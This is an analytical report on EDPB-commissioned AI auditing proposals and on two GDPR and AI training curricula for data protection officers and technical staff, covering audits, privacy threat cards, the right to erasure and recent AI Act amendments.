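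Copying the label's appearance could also cause legal trouble. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, nobody should use labels that mimic the energy label, even on products unrelated to energy. There is an exception for other labels that EU law provides for, such as the tyre label. A lookalike algo-score would therefore probably need its own legislation.

### What the grade leaves out

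The proposal does not specify how much each task counts, how many tasks separate an A from a B, or who awards the grade. The EDPB's 2024 report on the programme describes the deliverable as including a "methodology to produce scores", but Galdon Clavell writes only that it "begins to sketch" one.

Without minimum requirements, the score has the same problem she found in Nutri-Score. If every completed task raises the grade, a developer could offset a missing bias audit with other paperwork. Buyers would also learn little from the grade about how a system behaves. Two hiring filters could both earn credit for reporting their fairness metrics, even if one had a gap of 12 percentage points between men and women and the other a gap of one. Buyers would probably still read an A as a sign that the system was fair.

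Galdon Clavell replies that AI products and rules were "not yet mature", and that nobody knew which products would last or how regulators would turn legal duties into technical specifications. On this argument, rewarding good practice would encourage companies to develop their own safety measures and share them with regulators, who could then require them of everyone. This is a fair reason not to fix a numerical threshold for fairness too early, but it does not explain why the proposal names no grading body. The approach would also give companies considerable influence over the standards they later had to meet.

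### The AI Act and uptake

The AI Act has a closer equivalent to the leaflet than to the algo-score, since it does not require a letter grade. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare instructions for use, which cover such matters as the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. *Transparency in Healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2025) compares these instructions with what users in healthcare need to know. The instructions overlap with much of the leaflet, but they are compulsory and go to the organisations that use the system, whereas the leaflet would be voluntary and public. Galdon Clavell also proposes that developers publish figures on appeals and on the effect of each fix.

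No data protection authority or legislature is known to have adopted either proposal by December 2026. It is less clear whether any standards body has drawn on them. Neither the EDPB's web page for Galdon Clavell's project nor the EDPB's report on the programme's work in 2025 mentions any follow-up, though the report describes only three of the eight projects launched that year.

*Leaflet for Artificial Intelligence Systems (LAIS)*, a Brazilian master's thesis (Cruz, 2025), also starts from medicine leaflets but proposes a short, user-friendly sheet on a system's risks and who is responsible for them. The earlier leaflets it discusses are for ordinary software, so it is not clear evidence that Galdon Clavell's proposal has spread. In a survey of developers, users and researchers with expertise in AI, Cruz's leaflet received 94% approval. This is encouraging for the general idea, but it does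 not show that the public would understand or use such a leaflet.

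## The two training curricula

Greece's data protection authority requested the two curricula, which are for groups that need to understand each other. Almada's is for data protection officers, who know the GDPR but may never have built software, and Glerean's is for the technical staff whose work those officers have to question.

| | Legal curriculum (Almada) | Technical curriculum (Glerean) |
|---|---|---|
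| Main readers | Data protection officers | Cybersecurity specialists, developers and deployers |
| Assumed knowledge | The basics of the GDPR, but no technical experience | Some familiarity with AI deployment and privacy techniques |
| Format | About 15 hours of self-study | Five one-day workshops, or self-study |
| Structure | Three parts, 14 units, 42 sessions | Five modules, divided into chapters |
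| Online edition last modified | 30 January 2026 | 6 May 2026 |

### The legal curriculum

Almada has degrees in law and computing and has worked as a data scientist. Part I of the course (Units 1 to 4) introduces AI, the AI Act, cybersecurity and how AI systems fail. Part II (Units 5 to 9) follows a system from the decision to use AI through development, testing and deployment to monitoring. Part III (Units 10 to 14) covers fairness, transparency, privacy-enhancing technologies, large language models and technical standards.

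Each unit has three sessions, followed by multiple-choice questions, an answer sheet with comments and a topic for discussion. A fifteen-hour course allows about 21 minutes a session, enough for an overview but with little time for practice. Almada suggests that instructors with more time spend it on exercises and discussion.

The answer sheet for Unit 7 seems to contain a mistake. One question asks for the main limitation of relying only on accuracy metrics in high-stakes uses, and the sheet gives the answer as "Their values do not remain stable over time." But the unit warns that accuracy metrics often ignore fairness and robustness, which is another of the options. The comment on the answer explains why three options are wrong but does not mention the one about fairness and robustness.

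### Following the hospital through the course

Almada uses three invented organisations as examples: a large public university, a smart-toy company with about thirty workers, and InnovaHospital, a private non-profit hospital group. The group has plenty of patient data but too few technical staff to build advanced AI itself.

In Session 1.3, the hospital's executives want a tool that spots talented employees early, which the AI Act treats as high-risk because it can affect people's careers. They also want to use patient data to develop tools for diagnosis and personalised treatment. The hospital can hire specialists, buy finished products or rent AI as a service.

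Unit 7 turns to testing. A diagnostic system must keep working when a lot of data arrives at once or when measurements are poor. Almada also explains two common measures of a classifier, using student dropout as the example, and they apply equally well to the hospital. Suppose that 120 patients have a disease and the system flags 100 people, of whom 60 have it:

- Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease, or 60 ÷ 100 = 60%.
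- Recall is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, or 60 ÷ 120 = 50%.
- The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

The F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed illness may be much worse than an unnecessary follow-up test. The hospital therefore needs to look at precision and recall separately.

Session 7.2 covers four kinds of software test. Unit tests check one component, integration tests check whether components work together, system tests check the whole system, and acceptance tests check whether it meets users' needs. For the hospital, an integration test might show whether the diagnostic system can fetch live patient data from the hospital's servers without delays or errors.

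In Session 8.2, a hospital patient objects to the use of their data to train an outside company's diagnostic model. Almada says the hospital must then stop using the data for that purpose and make sure the company does not use it either. If the company trained its model on data from elsewhere, the hospital probably has no control over the training, and anyone whose data went into that model has to take the objection to the company.

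The hospital's talent-spotting tool is a good example for Session 8.3, on automated decisions, though Almada does not mention the hospital there. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In the 2023 *Schufa* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if it guides what others do. If managers rely heavily on the tool's ratings, those ratings might count too. The hospital would then need the employee's explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, or a law that authorises it. Consent would be a weak basis, since employees may not feel free to refuse.

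The hospital makes abstract rules easier to remember, but these sessions use it only in short examples. Learners never work through one of its projects from purchase to complaint, and they get no model answers to questions such as which contract terms the hospital should ask a supplier to accept.

### What Session 7.3 says about audits

Almada takes three types of audit from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and others:

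- In a white-box audit, the auditor can inspect a model's internal parameters and change them to see what happens.
- In a black-box audit, the auditor can only enter inputs and observe outputs.
- In an outside-the-box audit, the auditor examines how developers built the system, mainly through its documentation.

Almada treats white-box audits as the ideal, but they are slow and expensive, and supplier contracts may forbid them. They may also be impossible to complete. If InnovaHospital builds a medical chatbot on ChatGPT, for example, an auditor can examine everything the hospital has added but cannot see inside the language model.

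A black-box audit is easier to arrange, but the company could give the auditor a different version of the system from the one the public uses. The cause of a fault is also hard to trace in a black-box audit. Documentation may be incomplete or out of date. As a rule of thumb, Almada recommends more access for riskier systems, and says an auditor limited to black-box tests should also study the documentation.

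The session barely draws on Galdon Clavell's checklist. Almada mentions the EDPB's auditing project in one passage, as a source of criteria for deciding what a white-box audit should cover, and lists it among the references. The course does not explain the checklist's method. Citing it for white-box audits is also a little odd, because an auditor can complete most of the checklist without seeing the model's parameters.

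### The technical curriculum

Glerean's first module covers basic terms and the life cycle of an AI system. The second covers data collection and privacy-enhancing technologies, the third secure development and testing, and the fourth deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. The fifth contains audit checklists, use cases and a discussion of open problems. In the *Introduction* (2025), Glerean explains that the book has no formulas or code, so that managers and lawyers can follow it too. Developers will therefore need other material to learn how to implement the techniques.

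The introduction also describes how Glerean chose the topics. He turned the Greek authority's requirements into 52 statements of what a learner might want to know, and ChatGPT expanded these to 116. Reviewers rated the statements, and the book covers 70 of them. ChatGPT also drafted the learning goals and final quizzes, which Glerean revised, and AI tools improved the language and structure of many paragraphs. Glerean says he drafted everything else himself.

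*Auditing AI systems in practice*, the chapter with the checklists, raises some doubt about that. Two of its summaries come after lines such as "Here's your checklist card and summary for the provided checklist", which read like a chatbot's replies. The chapter also says that one collection, PLOT4ai, stands for "Privacy, Lawfulness, Oversight, and Trust for AI", when it stands for "Privacy Library Of Threats 4 Artificial Intelligence". The chapter's summaries are worth checking against the original documents.

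The chapter labels each checklist by audience, such as machine learning engineers or data privacy officers, and by type, such as ethics or system security. There are five entries:

- A draft international standard for assessing an AI system's impact, ISO/IEC 42005. The chapter still describes it as under development, although ISO published the final version in May 2025.
- PLOT4ai, a set of 86 "threat cards".
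- A checklist from Bavaria's data protection authority, which covers the type of AI, its training, its risks and its use in practice.
- A risk toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Users record each risk before and after safeguards, who is responsible for the safeguards, and when they will be in place. It follows the UK's version of the GDPR, so an EU organisation would need to check the legal references.
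- Galdon Clavell's checklist, which Glerean summarises in five steps from model card to adversarial audit.

The chapter describes checklists made by others but gives no advice on which to choose or how to combine them. It includes only PLOT4ai in full.

### How the threat cards work

Each card contains a question about a possible problem and recommendations for dealing with it, often with links to further reading. The table shows how many cards list each category first.

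| Category | Cards | What one card asks |
|---|---|---|
| Technique and processes | 14 | Is the task completely clear? |
| Accessibility | 6 | Can people with disabilities use the interface? |
| Identifiability and linkability | 3 | Can anyone link the data to individuals? |
| Security | 20 | Could an attacker steal the model? |
| Safety | 9 | Could a system failure harm users? |
| Unawareness | 3 | Do users need to know that they are dealing with AI? |
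| Ethics and human rights | 17 | Could the system deny people jobs or housing? |
| Non-compliance | 14 | Is there a lawful basis for using the data? |

One security card deals with membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain cancer, to predict how they will respond to treatment. An attacker who already has someone's record enters it and checks the model's confidence. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so a confidence of 99%, when similar records get about 80%, suggests that the person was in the training data and has therefore had cancer.

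The card recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. It also suggests neuron dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training, and model stacking, which combines several models. Another card, on attacks that reconstruct training data, advises strict access controls and a limit on the number of queries. A third card, on model theft, recommends rounding the confidence values that users see, because most honest users don't need several decimal places.

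These are sensible starting points, but the card on membership inference doesn't specify how much noise to add, how much this might reduce accuracy, or how to test whether the attack still works. The human rights cards are weaker. Six of them, including those on the right to life and on access to jobs, give the same general list of EU principles for trustworthy AI. None of the 86 questions is specifically about language models or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

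### Erasing a person from a trained model

Both courses discuss what happens when someone asks an organisation to erase personal data it has already used to train a model. Deleting the original record is not enough, because training may have spread information from it across billions of parameters.

Almada says that an organisation must comply with the right to erasure where it applies, even if doing so is technically difficult, and that a data protection authority could order it to delete the whole model. Almada regards this as a last resort and says that no EU data protection authority had used it when the course was written. Researchers are working on ways to remove a record's influence after training, or to keep some data in a separate store that a model can access and developers can wipe. Almada warns that these techniques may not yet satisfy the GDPR.

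The PLOT4ai cards in Glerean's chapter treat the problem as a design decision. Developers are supposed to consider, before they build anything, what will happen if people withdraw consent. According to the cards, retraining a model without the deleted record is expensive and often infeasible. A data protection officer who has read only Almada might ask for erasure too late, and a developer who has read only the cards might not realise that an authority could order the model's deletion. This is a good reason to teach the two groups together, as Glerean intends.

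The courses also complement each other on audits. Almada explains how much access an auditor needs, and Glerean collects questions to ask. For example, a developer can answer "yes" to the question about membership inference, but an auditor needs at least black-box access to test the answer.

### What has gone out of date

Almada submitted the legal curriculum in December 2024, the same month the EDPB published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The original text could hardly have taken the opinion into account, but there was another year to update the online edition. Its chapter *Data Protection and Large Language Models* still says that data protection authorities are discussing how to apply the law to these models and that more guidance is likely soon. It also treats the legal significance of a model memorising personal data as an open question.

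The opinion answers much of that question. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, according to *Large Language Models (LLM) GDPR Compliance*, a guide by the compliance company GDPRLocal. If InnovaHospital buys a language model, it therefore needs evidence of this before assuming that the model contains no personal data. Glerean's book does list the opinion in its bibliography.

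Some of the chapter's technical claims are also out of date. It says that even the best language models often struggle with simple mathematical problems, but the leading models now solve research-level ones. The chapter is still right that a false statement a chatbot makes about an identifiable person is personal data. It is also still right that customers know how they use a model but cannot change it, while the supplier can change it without knowing how each customer uses it.

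The AI Act changed on 27 July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the hospital's talent-spotting tool and a university system for selecting students would have to comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices from 2 August 2028.

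The regulation also rewrote the AI literacy duty taught in Session 8.1. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the new article expressly does not require any particular level of literacy. The European Commission had wanted to drop the duty on companies, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a version of it.

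Session 8.1 quotes the old wording, so a data protection officer should not copy that wording into a policy. The session's practical advice still holds, partly because Almada already read the duty as requiring best effort, with no fixed standard. The session recommends finding out what staff already know and then training them according to their jobs. Developers need to understand how a system works well enough to diagnose errors, operators need to know its limits and risks, and people who handle complaints need to know where the organisation uses AI.

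A new Article 4a also affects bias audits. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. Cuatrecasas explains that the new article extends this permission to other providers and to deployers, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. More changes may follow, since the Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case.

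### The community version

The EDPB expected the courses to age quickly, so when it published them in June 2025, it announced a one-year pilot of editions that outsiders could help update. It planned to put both texts in its Git repository, which records every change to a file, and to let anyone with an account propose changes or add comments. The licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0, lets anyone copy and adapt the courses, even commercially, if they credit the source, indicate any changes and share adaptations on the same terms.

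Both courses are online as web pages, but by mid-July 2026 only the technical one had instructions for contributing. In the legal edition, last modified on 30 January 2026, Almada invites contributions and promises links to the repository and a code of conduct "soon", but those links were still missing in mid-July. The EDPB and Almada will act as "facilitators", according to the page, but it does not specify who will decide whether to accept a disputed interpretation of the law.

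Glerean's introduction tells readers to report problems or submit changes through the book's repository. In an undated post, *Source of the EDPB SPE book now available at code.europa.eu*, Glerean says that the source files are public and that contribution guidelines are on the way. The online edition was last modified on 6 May 2026, but it is unclear from the date alone what changed or whether an outsider proposed it. The EDPB's project page still lists the community version as coming soon. It gives no start date for the pilot, but a year from the announcement would have ended in June 2026.

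At least one change to the text of the legal course is visible: large language models have moved from Unit 13 in the PDF to Chapter 14. The renumbering is incomplete, because the chapter refers readers to Chapter 12 for the disclosure rules in one place and to Chapter 11 in another. Outside readers could easily fix errors like this, or the doubtful quiz answer in Unit 7. Updating the course for Opinion 28/2024 or the new Article 4 is harder, since someone with legal expertise would have to write the changes and someone else would have to check them.

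### Reception and use

Outside notices have publicized the courses, but they are not evidence that anyone has used them. CADE, for example, recommends the technical curriculum to civil society groups to help them assess risks and take part in debates about AI governance.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much the courses are used. A company can train its staff with either course, and a university can put a chapter on a reading list, without asking permission or telling the EDPB. Proposed changes in the repositories would be easier to track, but they would only show who was editing the courses.
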